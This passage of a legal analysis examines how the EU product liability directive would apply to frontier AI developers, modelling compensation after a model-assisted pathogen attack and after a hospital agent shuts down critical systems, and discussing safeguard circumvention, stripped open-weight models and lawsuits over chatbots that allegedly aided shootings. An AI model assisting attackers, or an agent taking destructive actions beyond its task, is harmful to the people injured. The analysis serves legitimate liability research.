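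Suppose the average award for a death is 500,000 euros, and that the developer pays 250,000 for a serious injury, including treatment that insurers have paid for, and 10,000 for a slight one. The 10 billion euros of business and public losses exclude that treatment. The 500,000 figure is plausible for victims from several countries. If half the victims had the family in the table and the other half left the same relatives but no dependants, the average would be about 200,000 euros in Germany and 1.2 million in Italy.

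| Attack scenario | Loss (million euros) | Owed under the directive (million euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths | 3,600 | 500 |
| 2,000 serious injuries | 1,000 | 500 |
| 3,000 slight injuries | 120 | 30 |
| Business and public losses | 10,000 | 0 |
| Total | 14,720 | 1,030 |

The developer would owe 1.03 billion euros of a 14.72 billion euro loss, so r is 0.07. The share is this low because about two thirds of the loss is of a kind that the directive does not compensate, and the awards for the deaths and injuries it does compensate come to only 22% of the resulting loss to society.

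Under the alternative assumptions considered here, r stays between 0.05 and 0.12. It would be 0.05 with German awards for every death and 0.12 with Italian ones. Using the much lower value of roughly 1.2 million euros that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute assigns to a road death would raise r only to 0.08, because business and public losses make up most of the total. If 3,000 bereaved relatives also received 20,000 euros each for psychological injury, r would still be 0.07. If health insurers could not claim, and treatment accounted for 100,000 euros of each serious injury, r would fall to 0.06.

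Foreign victims could have a bigger effect on r. If the same epidemic also killed 4,000 people outside the EU, the loss would nearly double but the sum owed under the directive would stay the same, so r would fall to about 0.035.

The share would be higher in an attack that did little economic damage. But even if an attack caused only deaths, r could not exceed 0.14 with an average award of 500,000 euros. If such an attack killed a million people, the bill would be 500 billion euros, about a seventh of the value of the lives lost.

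### The agent scenario

When an agent shuts down hospitals and payment systems, almost the entire loss falls on organisations.

| Agent scenario | Loss (million euros) | Owed under the directive (million euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 deaths | 144 | 20 |
| Business losses | 10,000 | 0 |
| Total | 10,144 | 20 |

In this example, the developer would owe 20 million euros for a disaster that cost 10 billion, so r, the share of the loss it owes, is 0.002. Shoppers who could not pay for food and workers whose wages arrived a week late would have lost money, but their losses would not count as damage under the directive.

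The result depends heavily on whether the agent also damages things that private individuals own. Suppose it disabled 2 million home computers, and each cost 200 euros to repair. The developer would owe another 400 million euros, and r would rise to 0.04. Under the 1985 directive these owners would have received nothing, because each had to bear the first 500 ECU of property damage. The new directive abolished that threshold, so small losses can add up to a large liability if the owners claim.

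### The CrowdStrike outage as a test

On 19 July 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike caused losses with a similar distribution. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, banks and broadcasters lost their systems, and the University Hospital Schleswig-Holstein in Germany cancelled planned operations. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at 5.4 billion dollars.

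If the directive had applied, it would have covered almost none of the loss from the CrowdStrike outage. CrowdStrike sells mainly to organisations, so the crashed machines were work equipment, and a stranded passenger's hotel bill is a pure economic loss. The directive covers neither. A patient whose illness worsened because a hospital postponed her operation could have claimed. But to bring r up to even 0.01, CrowdStrike would have had to owe 54 million dollars, roughly the compensation for 100 deaths at the average award assumed above, and nobody has documented deaths on that scale. The outage therefore supports the very low r in the agent scenario, even though no AI model was involved.

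Businesses can still sue under national law, so r understates what a developer might have to pay in total. The size of the gap depends on the country and the contract. French law in principle compensates pure economic loss caused by fault, while the main German rule on negligence generally does not. Delta Air Lines put its loss from the outage at $500 million and sued CrowdStrike, whose lawyers said the contract limited any liability to single-digit millions. The directive's ban on such clauses would not have helped Delta, because it was claiming for its own losses.

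If the victims won their cases, the developer would owe far more under the directive for the attack than for the agent's failure, although the total losses are of similar size. Suppose one safeguard would make the attack one percentage point less likely, and another would do the same for the agent's failure. Before allowing for delay or the chance that the victims lose, the first would save the developer 10.3 million euros in expected compensation under the directive, and the second only 200,000. Victims of the agent's failure would have to be about 50 times as likely to win as victims of the attack before the directive gave the developer an equal reason to prevent both. Society would gain 147 million euros from the first safeguard and 101 million from the second, so a developer that counted only its liability under the directive would spend too little on either.

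## Can victims prove that a frontier model is defective?

In the formula for expected liability, q depends largely on the chance that victims can prove a defect and prove that it caused their losses. The directive makes both easier to prove than in an ordinary civil case. It does much less to settle how safe a general-purpose model has to be, which may decide the outcome in the attack scenario.

### What the public may expect of a model that can err

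Under Article 7 of the EU's product liability directive, a court has to decide what safety people are entitled to expect, even if many predict that chatbots will sometimes give dangerous answers. The court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design and presentation, its reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users and any recall.

Chatbots commonly carry a notice that they can make mistakes, so a developer could argue that this presentation means nobody is entitled to expect a model that is never wrong. This is probably right for ordinary errors. For example, a court is unlikely to find a safety defect if a chatbot suggests too much salt for a stew.

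The notice would not help the developer much after a catastrophe. Under recital 31, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. If warnings were enough, companies could lower the standard they had to meet by putting a disclaimer under the chat box. Advertising can also count against a developer. If it advertises that its model refuses to help with biological weapons, that claim is part of the product's presentation too, and the public may expect the refusals to work.

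Under Article 7, a product is not defective for the "sole reason" that a better product or an update is available. A developer that fixes a weakness in March therefore does not admit that its January version was defective. This is sensible, because otherwise every fix would create evidence against the company that made it. But if three rival models refused the attackers' request and the defendant's model complied, the victims could use the comparison alongside other evidence to show that better protection was possible.

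If a manufacturer keeps control of a product after releasing it, a court assesses the product's safety as of the moment it left that control. A developer can change a hosted model on any day, so a court could judge it by what people were entitled to expect at the time of the attack, even if the developer released it two years earlier. For a model that people have downloaded, the developer would have a better argument for an earlier date.

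Under Article 7, it is also relevant whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so. Frontier developers often run separate filters that block dangerous requests. A court might treat such a filter as a component meant to prevent damage, and its failure to stop the attackers would then count towards finding a defect.

### When the possible harm is extreme

The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled on products whose failure could kill. In *Boston Scientific* (case C-503/13, decided in 2015), a manufacturer discovered that a sealing component in some of its pacemakers could degrade and drain the battery early, and recommended that doctors consider replacing them. German health insurers sued for the cost of the operations. Nobody had examined the removed pacemakers, so nobody could show that those devices would have failed.

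The court held that patients are entitled to expect an especially high level of safety from pacemakers because they depend on them to stay alive. Where devices of the same group or production series had a potential defect, a court could therefore classify each of them as defective without proof that the individual device was faulty. The manufacturer also had to pay for the replacement operations if they were necessary to remove the danger. Recital 30 of the new directive adopts much of this reasoning, but it refers to a series in which a product has "already proven to be defective", whereas the ruling required only a potential defect.

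Victims of a frontier model could use the case to argue that the safety people may expect rises with the damage a product can do, so a model able to help an attacker kill thousands has to meet a far higher standard than one that only writes poems. The argument is strong, although the court was considering patients who rely on a device, not third parties. Victims could also argue that a hosted model is an especially clear example of a production series, because every customer uses the same weights. Once one family has proved the defect, other courts could adopt the finding for the remaining victims. The developer would reply that its customers run the model with different instructions, tools and filters, so a defect in one configuration might not exist in another.

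The pacemaker analogy fails in an important way because a language model that gives a dangerous answer may have no faulty part. Engineers knew how the pacemaker's seal was supposed to work and could identify the component that degraded. With a language model, victims would have to say what the developer should have built instead, and there is no established failure rate to compare the model with.

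### Getting hold of the developer's records

Article 9 lets a victim ask the court to order the developer to disclose evidence, but only after she has brought a claim and presented facts and evidence that make it plausible. Suppose a woman lost her husband in the attack scenario and the police found the attackers' conversations with the model on a laptop. Those conversations, together with a biologist's opinion that the model solved problems the attackers could not, would probably be enough for a disclosure order, while a newspaper report that "AI was involved" probably would not.

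The court could then order the developer to hand over relevant evidence at its disposal. In this case the most useful evidence would be its pre-release safety tests, reports of known ways around the filters, the attackers' account records and the internal discussion of whether to release the model. Under recital 42, the duty includes creating new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence the developer holds. The court can also require the developer to present complex digital evidence in an understandable form, so it could not simply deliver ten million lines of logs.

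Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and recital 42 warns against unspecific searches, so the widow could not demand everything the company has ever written about biology. Documents containing trade secrets are not exempt, but the court must be able to protect the secrets, for example by limiting who may read the papers and attend the hearing, or by releasing only redacted versions. These measures may keep other victims from learning what the first case uncovered, and those victims would then have to request the same documents themselves.

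Victims cannot obtain some evidence. A developer cannot disclose conversations it has deleted. Article 9 covers only the parties to the case, so it does not give a patient's family access to the logs of a hospital they have not sued. Under Recital 43, national law governs disclosure by third parties, disclosure before a lawsuit, and how precisely a victim must describe the documents she wants.

If the developer refuses to disclose the required evidence, the court must presume that the model was defective. But refusal creates no presumption about causation, so a developer with embarrassing test results could withhold them, accept the presumed defect and concentrate on arguing that it did not cause the deaths. The drafters may not have intended this. National penalties for refusing might deter it, but the directive does not set them.

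### What a court must presume

Refusal is one of five situations in which Article 10 makes a court presume something in the victim's favour unless the developer disproves it.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances | Defect |
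| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The scenario in which a hospital's staff-scheduling agent shuts down the intensive care network fits these rules fairly well. The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, and a scheduling agent that disables ventilators seems comparable. The developer might answer that the hospital gave the agent unsuitable permissions or contradictory instructions. Recital 46 justifies the presumption on the ground that the defect's existence is "undisputed" in such cases, so a developer with a credible alternative explanation could perhaps defeat the presumption. If the family establishes the defect, the causal link should be easier to prove, because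 an agent that takes destructive actions would be expected to damage systems.

In the attack scenario, the model may have worked as designed by answering a question, which is not an obvious malfunction. Recital 46 also limits foreseeable use to lawful behaviour for this purpose, which is a separate problem when the user is a criminal. Under recital 47, the presumption of typical causation depends mainly on similar earlier cases, and there may be none for a first attack of its kind. The victims would therefore need the last presumption in the table, which covers excessive difficulty.

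Recital 48 makes that presumption available to people harmed by AI. It lists machine learning among the technologies that can make a case too complex to prove, and gives the example of a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant has to argue that the difficulties are excessive, but does not have to explain how the system works or how its workings make the case harder to prove. The court decides on all the circumstances, and the developer can also contest whether the difficulties are excessive.

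The victim must then show that the product is likely to be defective or that the defect is a likely cause of the harm, depending on which she cannot prove. The directive does not define "likely". How much this helps her also depends on the country, because national law sets the ordinary standard of proof. German judges normally need to be certain enough that no reasonable doubt remains, so a German family that convinced the court its claim was 60% likely to be true would ordinarily lose but could now win. Italian courts already decide causation in civil cases on what is more probable than not, so the same evidence might have been enough there without the presumption.

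### Did the model make the difference?

To prove that the defect probably caused an attack, victims must compare what happened with what would have happened without the defect. The attackers could instead have read scientific papers, hired a chemist or used another company's model. Courts have long faced a similar problem in cases about toxic chemicals, because some exposed workers would have developed cancer anyway.

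The best evidence might be a test in which the developer gave volunteers a difficult laboratory task, some with the model's help and some without. If s₁ is the share who succeed with the model and s₀ the share who succeed without it, the chance that the model made the difference in a successful attempt is roughly

**(s₁ − s₀) / s₁**

Suppose 60% of attackers succeed with the model and 15% would succeed without it. Of every 60 successes with the model, about 15 would have happened anyway, so the chance that an attack succeeded because of the model is 45 out of 60, or 75%. A court could readily call the model a likely cause. If 40% would have succeeded without it, the chance would be only 20 out of 60, or 33%, and the victims would probably lose. If "likely" means more than 50%, victims can win only where the model more than doubled the attackers' chance of success.

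As a result, liability can deter a smaller increase in risk but not a larger one. A model that raises the attackers' chance of success from 40% to 60% adds 20 percentage points of risk, but its developer would owe nothing. A model that raises it from 5% to 15% adds only 10 points, but its developer would owe full damages, because two thirds of successful attacks would not have happened without the model. Liability would therefore give developers the most reason to prevent attacks that no other source makes easier, and little reason to avoid adding to a danger that is already considerable.

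The calculation assumes that the attackers resemble the volunteers and that the model never makes a capable person less likely to succeed. It also measures the effect of the whole model, while the directive requires the defect to have caused the damage. The model should therefore be compared with the same model carrying the safeguards that the public was entitled to expect. If the attackers would have bypassed those safeguards too, the defect made no difference. If rival models were just as helpful, the defendant would argue that the attackers would have used one of them instead. National law determines how much weight such a hypothetical carries. Where courts accept it, a developer would be protected from liability for its weak safeguards if its rivals' safeguards were also weak.

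### Does the AI Act supply a safety requirement?

Victims could avoid much of this argument about public expectations if they showed that the developer had broken a safety law. The EU's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, imposes special duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that the largest frontier models exceed. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of these models to test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the models against theft and intrusion.

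It is unclear whether a breach of Article 55 of the AI Act triggers the presumption of defect. Under Article 10 of the directive, victims must show that the *product* fails to comply with a mandatory product safety requirement meant to protect against the damage they suffered. A developer would point out that Article 55 regulates what a company does, such as running tests and filing reports, and that a company can neglect both while its model happens to be safe. These rules also target risks to the Union as a whole, so the developer could deny that they protect any particular patient or passenger.

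The victims have the better argument on the duty to mitigate. Systemic risks under the AI Act expressly include serious effects on public health and safety, and a model released without reasonable protection against mass-casualty misuse is itself unsafe, however one describes the company's conduct. Failing to report an incident on time has much less to do with the product itself. I expect courts to separate the duties in this way, but a national court could refer the question to the Court of Justice, which would take a year or two to settle it for the whole Union.

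Even if a court refused the presumption, Article 7 would still require it to consider relevant safety requirements and any intervention by the authorities or the developer, such as withdrawing the model after the attack. Under recital 34, an intervention does not create a presumption of defect, so a developer would not lose its case merely by taking a dangerous model offline. A developer that complied with the law could still be liable, because the directive exempts a manufacturer on that ground only if complying caused the defect.

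The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, makes these broad duties more specific. Its safety chapter covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model and harmful manipulation. Signatories commit to writing a safety framework, deciding in advance what level of risk they will accept and reporting on each model. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, so departing from it is not in itself a breach of a mandatory requirement. But providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, and a signatory that ignored its own risk limit would struggle to explain how else it had complied. A victim seeking disclosure can also ask for the safety framework and model reports by name.

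The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are much closer to traditional product safety law. They require a system to keep logs, allow human oversight and be appropriately accurate and robust. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as critical infrastructure, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Until then, victims cannot base a presumption on a breach of these rules. They also cannot rely on recital 46 when a system lacks the logs these rules would have required, even though logs may be the only record of what an agent did. Other safety laws, including those on medical devices, still apply.

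The delay has limited importance for severe harm because whether a system counts as high-risk depends mostly on its intended purpose. A general chatbot that helps an attacker would usually fall outside these rules even after 2027. The rules would cover the agent scenario only if they covered the agent's intended use.

### Would liability without defect work better?

Bertolini doubts that making proof easier is enough. He argues that the defect requirement and the development risk defence brought the logic of fault back into the 1985 directive "under the guise of strict liability", and that the revision leaves these limits in place. Few victims sued under the old rules, and fewer won. He expects the opacity of AI systems, and the number of people and companies involved in using them, to make suing and winning even harder.

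Others raised the problem of opacity before the directive was final. The law professor Philipp Hacker, in *The European AI Liability Directives* (2023), called the Commission's two proposals half-hearted because they relied mainly on disclosure and narrowly defined presumptions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged the EU to make developers of general-purpose systems strictly liable, partly because outsiders know so little about how these systems work.

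Recital 48 addresses much of this criticism. Victims no longer lose merely because they cannot see inside a model, and the agent's destructive behaviour may be visible enough to make a defect likely. The presumptions do less to address Bertolini's complaint about the defect requirement itself. They relieve victims of proving facts, such as how a filter failed, but a court must still judge what standard of protection against a determined attacker the public is entitled to expect. That judgment could be hard even if the court had every document in the developer's possession.

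Bertolini would make a single operator, the one who controls the system and benefits from its use, pay for harm from a high-risk AI system whether or not the system was defective. The operator could then recover the money from others in the supply chain. Victims would know whom to sue, and courts would have little need for disclosure or presumptions. But if a hospital used an AI agent, the operator might be the hospital. The developer would then pay only if the hospital recovered the money from it, which their contract might prevent. The proposal would also not cover the attack scenario if the attackers used an ordinary chatbot, which is not a high-risk system. The Future of Life Institute's version is aimed at general-purpose systems, so it comes closer to covering frontier developers.

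Member states cannot adopt either idea by strengthening their product liability laws. Article 3 forbids them to set stricter or looser rules than the directive on matters the directive covers. National versions should therefore differ less on the presumptions than on the points the directive leaves open, such as how precise disclosure requests must be and the penalties for refusing them. States can still create separate claims on other grounds, as Italy has done with its presumption of causation for harm caused by AI.

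### The British alternative

The United Kingdom is considering a different way to share the difficulty of proof. The new directive does not apply in Great Britain, but Northern Ireland must implement it, according to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026). British law still rests on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which uses essentially the same test as the directive: the safety that persons generally are entitled to expect. The Law Commission, the independent body that recommends law reform for England and Wales, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026. It acknowledges on its project page, *Product liability*, that it is unclear what courts should consider when applying the test, and that claimants may face significant hurdles in complex technical cases.

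The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) raised another problem for new technology. British courts assess a defect at the time of supply, so a victim may have no claim for one that emerges later. The Commission's proposals would stop producers from arguing that a defect arose after supply if they had modified the product or failed to provide updates, as Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026) explains. The proposals would also treat AI systems as products, and the Commission is consulting on whether AI models should count too, according to Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026). The answer could matter a good deal to a frontier developer whose model reaches the public through other companies' systems.

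The Commission's proposals differ from EU law mainly in cases where proof is exceptionally difficult. A claimant with an arguable case could require the developer either to accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50% and adjustable by a court, or to contest the claim and rebut a presumption of defect. Legal 500 notes that this presumption would apply only where the developer has better information than the claimant and it is fair to place the burden on the developer. The Commission does not propose a presumption of causation, but it asks for views on one.

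In a claim for 100 million pounds where the causal link is already clear, a developer that accepted the defect would pay 50 million. If it thought it had a 70% chance of failing to rebut the presumption, it would expect to pay 70 million by fighting, so it should accept. If it thought the chance was 30%, it would expect to pay 30 million by fighting, so it should fight. Leaving aside legal costs and any adjustment by the court, its expected payment would never exceed half the claim. Victims with good evidence would be better off under the EU's presumption, which can lead to full damages. Victims whose evidence makes a defect arguable, but not likely, could do better in Britain, because they might receive half where an EU court would award nothing.

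None of this is law yet. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, the Law Commission expects to publish its final report late that year, and the government would then have to decide whether to legislate, as Legal 500 points out. For some time, someone in London harmed by a model will have to persuade a court that software supplied over the internet is a product, then prove in the ordinary way that the model was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

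## Is the developer liable when a user turns the model to mass harm?

After an attack, the attackers may be dead, in prison or without money, so the victims' lawyers would turn to the developer of the model that helped the attackers. The EU directive allows such a claim only if the model was defective, and it is unclear whether complying with a criminal's requests can make a model defective.

### The attacker's crime does not excuse a defect

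Article 13 of the European Union's product liability directive forbids courts to reduce a manufacturer's liability because a third party's act also caused the damage. If a defect in the model helped the attackers, the developer owes the victims full compensation. It could then try to recover the money from the attackers, but this would rarely be worthwhile. The 1985 directive had a similar rule. Recital 55 adds the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. If a burglar opens a smart lock through a flaw in its software and injures the person inside, the lock's maker cannot have its liability reduced because the burglar also caused the injury.

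However, Article 13 does not make a product defective. The victims of an attack would have to show that the model lacked the safety people may expect. An ordinary kitchen knife has that safety, so its maker owes nothing to a stabbing victim.

The victims could argue that a safeguard which users can defeat is a vulnerability like the one in the lock. The developer would reply that a burglar is an outsider who turns the product against its owner, whereas the attackers were customers using their own accounts. Recital 115 of the EU's AI Act supports the victims, because it lists the circumvention of safety measures among the matters that cybersecurity for the most capable models should cover. The directive also protects anyone a defective product injures, so it matters little whether they own it.

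Under recital 55, a vulnerability makes a product defective only if it leaves the product less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The public can expect a lock to withstand a hard tug, but not a professional gang working on it for two days. A court would probably ask how much skill and time the attackers needed to get past the model's safeguards, and how well other developers' safeguards resisted the same attempts.

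A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect arose after release, but Article 11 removes this defence where the defect is a missing update that was necessary for safety and within the manufacturer's control. If researchers published a weakness in a hosted model in March and attackers exploited it in June, the developer could not defend itself by showing that nobody knew of the weakness at release.

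### Does criminal use count?

When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use. The directive's recitals narrow that phrase, so it may not cover criminal use, even though developers plainly foresee such use, since they build filters to stop it. Recital 31 includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as misuse by children or by a machine operator who loses concentration. Recital 46 includes uses beyond the intended and ordinary ones where they could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Releasing a pathogen is unreasonable and unlawful, so it seems to fall outside both descriptions.

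The directive's history also favours the developer. The Commission's 2022 proposal listed "reasonably foreseeable use and misuse" among the circumstances a court should consider, but the final Article 7 omits misuse. Bertolini reports that policymakers considered covering foreseeable misuse but dismissed the idea. This history is not conclusive, because recital 31 still covers some misuse, and the legislators may have been thinking of reckless consumers rather than a criminal's victims.

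One could also dispute whether recital 46 limits the test for defects at all. The recital explains the presumptions in Article 10, and its remark about lawful behaviour follows the example of the exploding bottle. On a narrow reading, it only prevents victims from relying on the malfunction presumption after a criminal use, and they can still prove a defect in other ways. On a broad reading, it defines "reasonably foreseeable use" wherever the phrase occurs. Courts usually give the same words in one law the same meaning, and this phrase appears in both Article 7 and Article 10. The wording about lawful behaviour also appears in the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, which suggests that the drafters borrowed a general definition.

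The victims' best argument against the broad reading comes from recital 32, under which a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective. People who exploit vulnerabilities to harm others usually break the law, so the recital would make little sense if unlawful behaviour never counted. The developer could reply that a hacker attacks the product while its owner uses it lawfully. That distinction fits the wording, but it would lead to an odd result, because a poisoning victim could have a claim if the poisoner broke into another customer's account but not if the poisoner paid for a subscription.

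A court could find for the victims without reading the word "use" broadly. The circumstances listed in Article 7 are only examples, and a breach of the AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risks could make a model defective whatever the public expects. Recital 110 of that act includes intentional misuse and chemical and biological risks among the systemic risks. If a court accepts that this duty concerns the safety of the model itself, the argument about foreseeable use matters much less. This is probably the victims' strongest argument against a frontier developer, but they could not use it against the maker of a smaller model.

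### Is the answer information or software?

In 2016, the Austrian newspaper Kronen-Zeitung published a column recommending grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. It mistakenly told readers to leave the horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. One reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours, suffered a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher. In *Krone* (C-65/20), the Court of Justice held in 2021 that the newspaper was not a defective product.

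The Court of Justice of the European Union treated the health advice as a service and the printed newspaper as only its medium, according to its press release on the case, *An article in a printed newspaper that provides inaccurate health advice* (2021). The advice was not one of the newspaper's inherent characteristics because it concerned neither the newspaper's presentation nor its use. *Product Liability for Information products*, a comment in the European Review of Private Law, agrees with the result but not with all of the court's arguments.

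A developer would compare its model to the newspaper, because the model's answer is also advice about something else, such as a microbe or a chemical, and harms nobody until a person acts on it. If wrong advice does not make a newspaper defective, correct advice should not make a model defective. Recital 13 excludes bare source code as well as information, so a developer could make the same argument about a harmful program that its model wrote and the attackers ran.

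The victims would answer that the column was separable from the newspaper, because the publisher could have printed a different column and the newspaper would have been the same kind of object. A model's answers, by contrast, come from its weights, training and filters, which are technical features that Article 7 requires the court to consider. Recital 13 covers software because it can cause damage "through its execution", and a model has to run to produce an answer.

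Under the directive, bad information can also make a product unsafe. Recital 17 treats the traffic data supplied to a navigation system as a component of that system, so its maker could be liable if false data sent a driver onto a closed bridge. Even before the directive was final, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi expected AI companies to rely on *Krone*. His article *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* (2024) suggests that courts might treat a model as a "related service" like that traffic data, and notes that *Krone* was a much simpler case about a finished product. This suggestion fits a model built into a car or a medical app better than a chatbot that attackers use directly.

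The victims have the better argument when they claim that a safeguard failed. Unlike a newspaper, which cannot check who is reading it, the model a frontier developer sells is supposed to refuse certain requests. A court could find the refusal system defective without deciding that the information was a product. The more the model adapted its help to the attackers, for instance by diagnosing their mistakes, the less that help would resemble a newspaper column. If the model itself broke into a hospital's network on the attackers' instructions, the objection that information is not a product would hardly apply, because the software would have caused the damage directly.

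A national court would probably refer this question to the Court of Justice because of its importance. If the developer won, the victims could still sue for negligence under national law, as the reader of the horseradish column could, but they would have to prove that the developer was careless without the help of the directive's presumptions.

### Would the attackers have succeeded anyway?

The victims must also show that the attack would probably have failed without the defect, unless the court presumes causation and leaves the developer to prove that the attackers would have succeeded anyway. That presumption may matter a great deal, because the best evidence of what the attackers could have done without the model is in their heads and on their computers.

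Circumstantial evidence may be enough to prove causation. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a case about a hepatitis B vaccine and multiple sclerosis, the Court of Justice allowed national judges to infer a causal link from serious, specific and consistent evidence, such as how soon the illness followed the vaccination, even though medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link. But it did not allow them to presume a link whenever certain facts were present. If police found that the attackers had failed for six months, subscribed to the model and succeeded three weeks later, the victims could make a similar argument.

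The developer might also argue that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation. The directive does not define causation, and some national courts hesitate to hold one person liable for what another freely chose. They are much less hesitant where the first person had a duty to prevent that choice. For example, a security firm that leaves a bank unlocked cannot escape liability by pointing to the robbers. Article 13 assumes that a defect and a third party's act can both cause the same damage, so it would conflict with a national rule that a crime always cancels the developer's liability.

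If attackers needed one company's model to plan the attack and another's to solve a technical problem, and both models were defective, Article 12 would make each company liable for the whole loss. If the two models gave the same help and either would have been enough, each company could argue that the attack would have happened without its defect. Many legal systems have special rules to stop both companies from escaping liability this way, but the directive has none.

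### The American lawsuits

By early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether an AI developer must pay for a user's violence against other people. The closest cases are American. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted more than 50 suits against OpenAI as of September, 30 of them newly filed over a single school shooting.

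That shooting took place on 10 February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of violent content but did not tell the police, and the shooter later opened a second account. Survivors accuse the company of a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). The province has also sued OpenAI (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

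In November OpenAI asked a federal court in California to dismiss 41 of these suits. It argued that free speech protects chatbot conversations, that it did not have a therapist's duty to warn, and that ChatGPT is a dynamic online service, not a tangible product (Infobae, *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo*, 2026). The judge had not ruled on these arguments by early December. She had ordered the publication of most of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT (Infobae, *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT*, 2026), and was due on 17 December to hear OpenAI's request to move the cases to British Columbia.

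The suits over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people, are closer to a claim under the directive. The family of one victim, Tiru Chabba, alleges that ChatGPT helped the accused man plan the attack, including working out when the campus would be busiest. *Family of Florida mass shooting victim sues OpenAI in US court* (CNA, 2026) reports that the family accuses OpenAI of designing a defective product. OpenAI's spokesman told Gold (2026), in *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim’s family alleges in new lawsuit*, that ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reports that the company asked the court in October to dismiss three suits, arguing that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product.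 The plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss those too, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

Two other disputes are at an early stage. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusion that she was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge ruled only that his estate's suit could proceed alongside a state suit for his mother's estate, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. James Gates claims that ChatGPT drew up a plan for his wife to poison him. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that prosecutors had dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence.

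Some of OpenAI's defences would fail under the directive, which covers software even when a company supplies it as an online service. Its argument about factual information would remain available in two forms, as the *Krone* objection and as a claim that the attacker would have found the same facts elsewhere. The second claim is probably stronger after a shooting than after a pathogen attack, because many people know how to fire a gun and very few can make a biological weapon.

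The directive would also be a poor fit for the main accusation in the Tumbler Ridge cases. OpenAI's safety system flagged the account, and Infobae reports that the plaintiffs allege two employees who reviewed it recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. The alleged failure was therefore the company's decision not to do so, and European victims would normally have to bring a complaint about a company's conduct as a negligence claim. A public body like British Columbia could not recover its own losses under the directive.

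### Models that anyone can download

If the attackers had downloaded a free model instead of buying access to one, the developer would probably invoke the exclusion for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. That exclusion requires a licence that lets people use the software as they like. Meta's licence for its Llama 3 models prohibited a list of uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so those models would probably not qualify.

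It is harder to determine when a free release is commercial. The directive can cover free products, such as those a company gives away in a sponsoring campaign (recital 26). There is more guidance in the Cyber Resilience Act, a regulation on software security that the EU adopted on the same day. Under its recital 15, supplying software can be commercial if the company intends to make money from it, for example by providing a platform through which it earns money from other services. A court could apply the same idea to a developer that publishes a model to attract customers to its cloud business. A university that publishes a model for research would normally remain exempt. The directive is unclear about companies that release models mainly to recruit engineers or weaken a competitor.

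Suppose a developer released a model commercially, and someone removed its safeguards before the attackers obtained it. Under Article 8, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially is liable as a manufacturer. But a change the developer foresaw may not count as substantial, and frontier developers know that people strip safeguards from published models. If the developer recorded this risk in its initial assessment, the person who removed the safeguards might therefore not be liable as a manufacturer. A company that sold the stripped model under its own name would still be liable, because the directive treats it as the manufacturer. A hobbyist who posted it for free would usually be outside the directive.

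The original developer would argue that the model was safe when released and became defective only when somebody altered it. The victims could reply that it was defective from the start, because a model capable of mass harm should not depend on safeguards that strangers can remove. They could also argue that the alteration was within the developer's control, which Article 4 extends to changes by others that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to". A licence that allows anyone to modify the model looks like consent. The developer could respond that it cannot update or recall copies that people have already downloaded, and that its licence forbids harmful uses.

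If courts accepted the developer's side of these arguments, the directive would give developers a perverse incentive to publish their models for free. Doing so could reduce their expected liability, even though they could no longer block attackers or repair weak safeguards.

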